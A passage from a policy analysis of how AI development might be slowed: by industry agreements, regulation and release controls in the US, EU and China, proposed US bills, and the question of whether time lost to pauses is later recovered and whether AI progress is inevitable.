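Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. An agreement could protect the leader's position, and strict safety rules could burden small competitors more than large ones. Karpf supports regulation and agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Berkowitz suggests another motive, since voluntary restraint may be the companies' only way to avoid harsher rules.

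A slowdown would still be real if companies had a commercial motive for it, but the motive would affect which kind of slowdown they accept. A leading company has more reason to support a limit that keeps rivals behind than one that makes it give up its lead. Outside evaluators and a limit written by someone other than the companies would help guard against rules that favor the leader.

Sacks and others fear that an American slowdown would mainly help China. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. American negotiators could test whether China would accept a limit, which Xi's remark doesn't establish. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the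 United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

### What a joint slowdown would look like

There is good evidence that many people at the top of the industry are willing to slow down if others do, but none that their companies have slowed down together. The clearest sign of a joint slowdown would be a written numerical limit with a start date, accepted by at least Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and later reports from evaluators that all three had changed their plans to meet it. The reports would need to cover internal models and research agents as well as public releases.

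Evidence would be especially convincing if a company kept to the limit while a rival was about to overtake it, or if several companies left chips idle or moved them to safety work with no shortage or security incident to explain it. Between countries, the equivalent would be inspectors gaining access to large data centres in both the United States and China.

Public capability scores would take longer to show a joint slowdown. If the time horizon's late 2026 growth rate were halved, the horizon would be about 44% shorter after six months than otherwise. The uncertainty for a single model can be larger than that, so researchers would need results from several companies' models to detect the slowdown. They would also need the evaluators' records to tell an agreed slowdown from a lull like the one in 2023.

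## Regulation and government control of releases

A law could impose the limit that companies have not agreed on, and it would bind every developer in the country at once. Its effect on the pace of AI development would depend on whether it covered the use, release or training of models. Rules on use restrict what people may do with models that are already available, and rules on release set conditions for offering models to the public. Only rules on training act directly on frontier development, because they restrict how developers build models.

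Nearly all existing law covers use or release. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the order did not limit those runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety plan and have a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

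### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The ban was sudden and covered only one country, so researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in activity in Italy after its ChatGPT ban with the change in Austria and France. Among Italian programmers who listed a company or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half. The drop lasted two business days. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and programmers with no listed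 organisation showed no effect.

Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. Google's index of searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day of the ban. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week.

A larger study did not find the same large drop in output. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced their first paper, covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days before and after the ban. The share of users who did any productive work on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points from about 23%, with a standard error of 0.8, so an overall fall of more than about 4% is unlikely. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be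 active in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. But the chance that a user closed an issue, such as a bug report, fell by about a third. *Beyond Code* (2025) instead finds an immediate 8.7% fall in Italian users' productivity, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

The ban restricted use only in Italy, and OpenAI's researchers kept their access. Most Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

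### What reached Europe late

Companies have often released AI products in the European Union (EU) months after releasing them elsewhere.

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
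| Google's AI summaries in search | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | 1 month |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | nearly 3 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | licence excludes EU developers | no release |

The clearest cases of regulation delaying releases involve data protection law. In June 2023 Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it enough information about Bard, and Google postponed the launch. A year later the same regulator asked Meta to hold off training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta delayed its assistant. Meta also withheld its vision models, which it blamed on unpredictable regulation.

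The EU's AI Act can't have directly caused any of these delays, because its duties for general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2025. Companies may have been cautious in anticipation. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, five days after those duties began.

All the products that were released late already existed and were in use elsewhere. The AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, but it can keep training the model.

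The EU's timetable slipped too. A code of practice explaining the duties for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 and came out in July. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year after they began, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

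### China's registration rules

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should keep at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those they sample.

Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, five and a half months later. Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen took about five months, from April to September. Registration doesn't account for the whole wait, because regulators were still writing the rules for much of it and both companies were still improving early versions. By the end of 2023, 64 services had registered, and by the end of 2024, 302 had.

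Baidu kept developing its models while the public waited, and announced an improved one, Ernie 3.5, in June. The rules exempt development that does not involve a public service, so they put no direct limit on training. But they can make Chinese developers look further behind than they are. If researchers date models by public launch, a five-month wait for approval adds five months to China's measured lag, even if Chinese companies train new models just as quickly.

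### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model when they release it, and submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

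No developer has publicly blamed SB 53 for a late release or a postponed training run, and the law does not require anyone to wait for approval. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. If the accusation was right, SB 53 did not delay a release that violated it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes choices California is still making about how to implement the law, which could make it stricter in practice.

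Compute thresholds can also miss important models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold, although the law also counts later fine-tuning. Kimi K2 Thinking is below even the EU's threshold, which is lower than California's.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government took two of the world's most capable models off the market in June 2026 without passing a new law. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

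The order affected Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The government did not publish its order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. It calls the decision arbitrary because the government had neither formally tested the models nor agreed on a threshold for what was too dangerous. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not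 require them to.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government relaxed the order in late June. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the letter. Bove (2026) covers the truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted users. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration.

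There is no sign that either company trained its next model more slowly as a result. Both measures restricted access to models that already existed. Any direct effect on research most likely came from the ban on access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Suppose a third of its researchers were foreign nationals, and the new models made research 20% faster than the older models those researchers could still use. Over 19 days, Anthropic would have lost the equivalent of about one day's work by all its researchers. The loss could have been greater if the letter also covered unfinished models in the same families, because foreign researchers might then have had to stop working on them.

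### Up to 30 days before release

In the same month, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to a comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

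Participation in the new framework is officially voluntary, and Just Security argues that the president could not have required licences without authority from Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed government testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Anthropic's experience in June gave other companies a strong reason to cooperate. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check how long reviews take.

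A 30-day review can delay a model by less than 30 days. If a company would have spent three weeks testing the finished model anyway, and the government tests it at the same time, the model comes out nine days late. At the late 2026 growth rate, delaying every model by the full 30 days would keep the best public model's time horizon about 17% shorter than it would otherwise be, but the horizon would grow just as fast.

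Stratfor warns that the administration's restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so Chinese developers can publish theirs without a review. If only American releases came a month later, China's measured lag would shrink by a month without any change in the speed of research. Chinese companies would also have to wait a month longer to distil each American model, which might slow them a little.

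### How a late release could slow development

A release delay can affect later models through lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.6 billion. If the two withdrawn models had brought in 25% of that, and no customer had switched to an older Claude model, the 19-day withdrawal would have cost about $600 million, or 12% of what Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the following quarter. The real loss was probably much smaller, because Fable 5 was new and the order did not cover older models. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. A six-month withdrawal would be far more serious, especially if investors began to doubt that the company could sell its next model.

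Delaying a release also delays what developers learn from users. Real conversations reveal failures that tests miss, and some companies train on them. But people keep using the previous model in the meantime, so developers still get most of this information. Privacy rules can affect the data for longer. During the Italian ban, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of its training data.

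Government reviews can lead companies to do safety work earlier. A company that expects a review may move researchers from capability work to safeguards before it has finished the model. A modest shift of staff probably delays progress by only a few days, or less if the company would have done the same work later. The delay could be much longer if reviewers found a flaw that the company could fix only by retraining the model.

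Internal use works against all of these effects, because the company can keep building on a finished model while officials examine it. A rule that applies only to public release does not restrict that work, so the company's internal models can move further ahead of the ones the public can use.

### The bills before Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in whether they could limit development itself. The table adds two narrower proposals, described in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) and *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

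| Proposal | Main power or duty | Could it limit the growth of capability? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government tests before internal or public use | yes, by limiting its rate or the inputs to development |
| MONITOR Act | government approval before release | only indirectly |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | only indirectly |
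| Sanders and Casar's bill | ban on artificial superintelligence | yes, by setting a ceiling |
| AI Kill Switch Act | developers must be able to slow or shut down their systems | no, it acts on running systems |

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make developers keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Testing would come before internal use, so a company could not simply keep a dangerous model for its own research.

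A limit on inputs would be the easiest to check. If CAISI let a company's research compute double each year instead of quadrupling, the company's time horizon would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6 in the growth model of Whitfill and colleagues. The slowdown would be smaller if methods kept improving without much extra compute, so the power to restrict automated research could matter as much as a limit on chips.

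A direct limit on capability would avoid that problem but would require a better measure. Under a limit of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 1.7-point revision to GPT-5.2's score would have used up about six weeks of permitted progress. A company could reasonably challenge such a result in court.

Another weakness is that most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt dangerous models would begin almost immediately. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times during the wait, so a time horizon of one week's work now would grow to about 32 weeks' work.

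*How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), argues that domestic rules of this kind would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. This partly answers Stratfor's objection, but a Chinese developer that relied mainly on its own research would still gain on American companies.

Congress has considered weaker approaches too. A comment in *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls the draft Great American AI Act a "visibility" bill because it relies on audits and published safety frameworks. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years, which could block a stricter limit from California. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks a draft bill Anthropic circulated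 in October might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei has since set out principles for legislation that include a speed limit on AI that builds its successors.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and its text is still open for comment, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump could still veto a bill. Florida could limit development sooner, as it is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

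## Whether lost time is made up afterwards

A law or an agreement that halts AI development will probably end at some point, and developers may then progress faster than they did before. If they do, the halt will delay later models by less time than it lasted.

### Two models of a delay

*Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman for the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple models of progress after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length *p* delays every later AI model by *p*. In the other, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and developers jump back to it when they resume. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies in between but doesn't know where.

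One formula covers both models and the cases between them. Let D be the doubling time of the time horizon and *r* the share of the lost time that developers win back. Once they have finished catching up,

horizon with the pause = horizon without it × 2^(−(1 − r)p/D)

*r* is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. At the late 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-week pause means 0.38 fewer doublings. If progress then resumes at the old rate, the time horizon at every later date is 77% of what it would have been without the pause. If developers recover half of the lost time, it is 88%. The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours and assumes that any catch-up takes three months.

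| Time horizon in hours | End of the pause | 6 months after it began | 12 months after it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 52 | 127 | 403 |
| Old rate resumes | 40 | 97 | 309 |
| Half the time recovered | 40 | 111 | 353 |
| All the time recovered | 40 | 127 | 403 |

To recover everything in three months, developers would have to progress almost one and a half times as fast as usual.

The two models also differ on what happens to a company that pauses alone. A leader that pauses for longer than its lead stays behind its rival if its progress resumes at the old rate, but eventually regains the lead if it fully catches up. Safety researchers gain less with full catch-up, because the six extra weeks they get with today's models are subtracted from their time with the next ones.

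The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives a middle case. In this model a developer's compute doubles every six months, about as fast as OpenAI's has grown, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A pause costs a fixed amount of research, which the developer can later do in less time because it has more chips. If a capability would have arrived *t* months after the start of the pause, it now arrives after *t′* months, where

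2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(p/12) − 1

A developer that pauses for six weeks recovers about half the lost time after a year. A capability that was a year away arrives three weeks late, and one that was two years away arrives 11 days late. Whitfill and colleagues' growth equations imply something similar. If chips keep arriving during the pause, the first training run after it can be as large as it would have been anyway, and only the methods are behind.

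### What determines how much developers recover

Gan's result depends on compute growing throughout the pause. That is realistic if only training is banned, since companies would still want chips to serve customers. Those customers would also keep paying, and their use of existing models would generate data.

Progress in methods is harder to predict. Researchers could keep looking for better ones, though the best methods seem to depend on large experiments. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith starts from a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly in a pause that reduced research and the compute available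 for experiments, but automated research could speed up progress.

Some work has to happen in sequence. A developer can't analyse a training run before it finishes, and more chips don't speed up construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts construction time at two years for a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, and four to five years for Meta's larger Hyperion project. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. If a halt stopped this work too, developers would need a long time to recover, however much money they had.

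Skipping a generation of models may also deprive developers of knowledge they need for the next one. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if a model of its size had been trained in 2018. If methods improved 2.8-fold a year until OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, the 2018 model would have been about as good as one trained in 2022 with a sixtieth of the compute. So a developer with plenty of chips but old methods would still be far behind. Experience also matters. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ operations, about 20 times the estimate for Grok 4, to go better if the developer has done one a tenth that size a year earlier.

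Better models also help a developer build the next ones by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and researchers, and speeding up research. A developer that pauses loses some of these benefits, so it is less likely to catch up fully.

### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for past cases of catch-up. It looks for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress while an important input kept improving. It finds only one case in which an external halt led to faster growth, and concludes that catch-up is "at least uncommon".

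Progress in the land speed record stopped in 1939, as industry turned to war production, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them fairly easily after 1958. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record's annual increase jumped from 1.8 miles per hour to 164 around the time of the first jet cars. Within two years the record had almost returned to its pre-war trend, and then it stalled again. This is consistent with lost time being made up afterwards, but few people were competing and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, someone might have tried a jet engine much sooner.

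Warships are a more doubtful example of catching up. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship construction until 1936. By one count, the US Navy grew from 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945, and many of the new ships were aircraft carriers, which had become far more useful as aircraft improved. But that count mixes warships with support vessels, and some of its figures are wrong by a factor of ten. Most other great powers show no similar jump. The war alone is also enough to explain the growth, since the United States would have built a huge fleet to fight Japan even without the treaty.

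The graph that looks most like catch-up is the one for optical cables, where progress paused for a technical reason and then rapidly returned to the trend. The fourth generation of cables needed three changes to work at once, so it came late and brought a larger improvement than earlier generations. Nuclear power shows how unusual it would be to expect full catch-up. Supporters think lighter regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper to build, as they were in the 1960s. If costs had kept falling at their 1960s rate, reactors would now be a million times cheaper, which nobody expects lighter regulation to achieve.

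The survey is weaker evidence than "several hundred graphs" suggests, because only a graph with an external halt can test the question, and there were few of those. Its proposed explanations are more useful, since one can check whether they apply to AI:

- Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later.
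- A ban drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled staff.
- Suppliers improve an input more slowly when one of their main customers stops buying it.

None of these matters much for a six-week pause. Over several years, the first two could matter a lot, while the importance of the third depends on whether AI companies keep buying chips to serve customers. Some halts last for decades. According to AI Impacts' list of technologies whose progress stopped, the record for the highest crewed flight had not risen since 1970.

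### AI developers that started late or stopped

xAI's Grok 4 nearly matched GPT-5 only two years after Musk launched the company. A newcomer with enough money and chips can therefore make up years of experience very quickly, although xAI used far more compute.

xAI's case is good evidence that one company can catch up with others, but much weaker evidence about a halt across the whole frontier. xAI could hire people who had worked on earlier models and use methods that other companies had published. If every leading developer stopped, none would have a competitor ahead of it to copy. The same caution applies to Moonshot, which narrowed its lag behind American models in early 2026.

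The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are more relevant, because leading developers stopped some of their own work. Both companies kept most of their staff, chips and customers, which made it easier to catch up. But Heath reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its August pause, and those resources were not used to prepare the next training run. The delays were too short for public capability scores to show how much time either company recovered.

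### Why the choice of lever matters

If a law froze the size of training runs for two years while a leading developer's stock of chips kept quadrupling every year, the developer could start a run 16 times as large as its last one when the law expired. That would add 1.8 doublings to the time horizon, based on the relationship Whitfill and colleagues measured. Two years of progress at the old seven-month doubling time is 3.4 doublings, so the extra chips alone would recover about half the loss. At the late 2026 rate, two years is 6.7 doublings, and the chips would recover about a quarter. Any better methods researchers found in the meantime would add to the recovery.

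Companies could probably make up much of the time lost to the simplest pause that Lifland and colleagues propose. The pause would make them use all their compute to serve customers, so they would keep earning money and have reason to buy more chips. Lifland and colleagues also warn that companies might generate training data in advance and that people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

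A limit on chip production, by contrast, leaves no stockpile of chips. When the limit ended, developers would have few more chips than before, and factories would need time to expand. Progress would then resume at roughly its old rate, though chip designers might have used the time to develop better chips. Stein-Perlman likewise expects no overhang from measures that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas.

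How much lost time is made up also depends on who faces the limit. If the United States lifted its export controls, Chinese developers could buy chips from factories that already exist, so they could recover faster than the whole world could after a general limit on production. Companies can also catch up after a power shortage if they keep buying chips they can't yet switch on.

### The overhang objection

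An overhang is the amount by which developers could quickly raise capability if a restriction ended. Critics of pauses argue that a large overhang would make later progress dangerously abrupt. They say safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models, and Carlsmith adds that society might not have adapted to the built-up progress.

Much of the recent debate concerns Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be nearly 120 times as large after a five-year pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the agreement broke down, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been an agreement.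 Unused methods would also accumulate, because companies would have to publish new algorithms even when the agreement banned their use. A country that left the agreement could use all of them almost at once.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster race can hardly make things worse. Forethought contrasts this with a world where the risk is 10% and a lack of compute would have prevented runaway progress. In that world, the stockpile could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

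A growing stockpile of chips could also make an agreement harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind the leader. When the pause begins, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. After two years of compute growth it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to detect the cheating and respond. At the monitoring costs Gan assumes, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 months if those costs are halved. The numbers are illustrative, but the time to respond shrinks whenever chips accumulate while the frontier stays fixed.

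Catching up after a pause normally returns developers only to where they would have been, so the pause doesn't make any capability arrive earlier. This only partly answers the objection, because progress through the most dangerous stages could still be faster.

A better reply is that the abruptness depends on how the restriction ends. Stein-Perlman suggests raising a limit on training gradually instead of removing it all at once. Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* raises the question of whether an agreement should also limit how fast chips accumulate, which would address the cause of the problem.

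The objection is also weak against short pauses. Fully making up the time lost in a six-week pause would raise the time horizon in the earlier example from 40 hours to 52, a smaller increase than many new models bring.

Faster progress after a long pause does not necessarily raise total risk. In Gan's scenario, AI would normally take 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts. A year's pause at the start delays the end of that period by only about five months. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during the pause, because the developer spends less time running the later, more dangerous models. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because a more dangerous model is already in use during the pause. Both results assume that training a more capable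 model is no riskier when developers do it quickly, which people who worry about an overhang doubt.

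## How far the course of AI was open to choice

Catch-up brings developers back towards the path they would have followed without a halt. People who call AI inevitable think that something fixed this path in advance, but they can mean that a capability will arrive eventually, that it will arrive by a certain date, or that it will arrive in a certain form. Steering the pace of AI only requires the date to be open. Someone can believe that a capability will arrive eventually and still think its date and form are open.

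### The case for inevitability

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own logic and drives social change. Its best-known evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined their list with several others and mapped 1,546 cases (Kelly, 2010). According to *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's theory, Ogburn thought a culture's stock of materials and concepts made inventions inevitable.

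In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", and that the ones made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates this with Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton (1963) adds that historians, engineers, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out the pattern.

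Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* offers two further kinds of evidence: some trends, such as Moore's law, hold steady despite attempts to shift them, and continents with little or no contact developed technologies in a similar order.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the argument to AI. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor. In their account, existing technology determines what people can invent next, someone soon invents it, and any country that refuses a technology with large advantages falls behind. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI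 trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

That two-year gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia's revenue depends on how many chips customers ordered, so earlier spending decisions partly determined when enough compute existed. GPT-4 is also a single example, and nobody can list the models that were possible in 2020 but that no one has thought of yet.

Allan Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defended a more careful version in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. He argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. At a small scale, people make real choices, and the bicycle's eventual design was not obvious early on. Across whole societies and long periods, military and economic competition removes those choices, because groups that pass up an advantage lose ground to groups that take it. In a 2025 interview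 with 80,000 Hours, he said that technology "merely opens the door" and that competition "forces us through". One of his examples of a system that resists being moved off its course is the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the Second World War.

Dafoe's version is easier to test, because it implies where restraint should work. If competition is what forces adoption, people should be able to hold back a technology that gives its users little advantage over rivals, or one that rivals can't build. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) likewise says determinism is right to take physical limits such as energy seriously, but understates how much institutions and interests shape a technology.

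### How often inventors duplicate one another

A list of 1,546 multiples leaves out the inventions that only one person made, so it doesn't show how common multiples are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein model in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. Among American patents, the rate was at most about 0.02%.

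These rates can be turned into a rough estimate of how long the world would wait if the original discoverer had given up. If the chance that someone else makes the discovery is *h* each year, then

chance that nobody has made it after *n* years = (1 − *h*)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance that nobody makes it in 20 years | Time for half of such ideas to reappear |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 27 years |
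| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | one in a million | 1 year |

Clancy thinks 10% may be realistic for ideas that scientists can see will matter, because many more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. He concludes that the loss of any one person is fairly unlikely to change the main lines of science and technology, but could well change their smaller offshoots. The discoveries most easily lost are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand.

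Periods of isolation support this. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Yet the sudden arrival of Soviet ideas may not have had a large effect on the quality of American mathematics, perhaps because each side had already found the most important results.

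AI has moved from one end of this range to the other. Before 2012, few people expected neural networks to become the basis of a huge industry, so the field depended on a small number of stubborn researchers. In 2026, several companies with billions of dollars are looking for the same improvements. If they all expect a method to be valuable, a yearly chance of 50% or more that someone finds it seems plausible. So any one inventor's choices probably had far more effect on the date of an advance in 2005 than they do now.

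### Choices that sped AI up

Drago's *Technocalvinism* argues, in reply to Barnett and colleagues, that modern AI is itself a technology that people chose to speed up. Google published the transformer design, although keeping it secret might have earned the company more money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with wealthy donors who promised $1 billion and expected no return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect the product to succeed.

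Drago thinks choices like these have brought general AI "decades closer", but he gives no method for the estimate. His evidence is that experts' forecasts of the time left until general AI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. This shows that progress was faster than the experts expected, but not how much of the difference came from these choices. Rough estimates are possible for some of these choices, and for an earlier stroke of luck involving video games.

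In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the computers of the day, rather than because they are the best. Nvidia and its competitors developed graphics chips to draw video games, which takes many simple calculations at once. Neural networks need the same kind of calculation. In 2009, researchers at Stanford reported training some networks up to 70 times as fast on a graphics chip as on an ordinary processor. In 2012, a team in Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming cards, and its win in an image-recognition contest persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks.

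Without gamers, researchers might have had to wait for ordinary processors to catch up with graphics chips. If compute per dollar had doubled every 21.3 months, as training compute did before 2010, closing a tenfold gap would have taken about six years and a 70-fold gap about 11. The delay would probably have been shorter, because a rich company could have spent more. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with ordinary processors, a job that three machines with graphics chips could do the following year. Google also needed only 15 months to develop and install its first AI chip, though it might not have wanted one if graphics chips hadn't already made neural networks useful.

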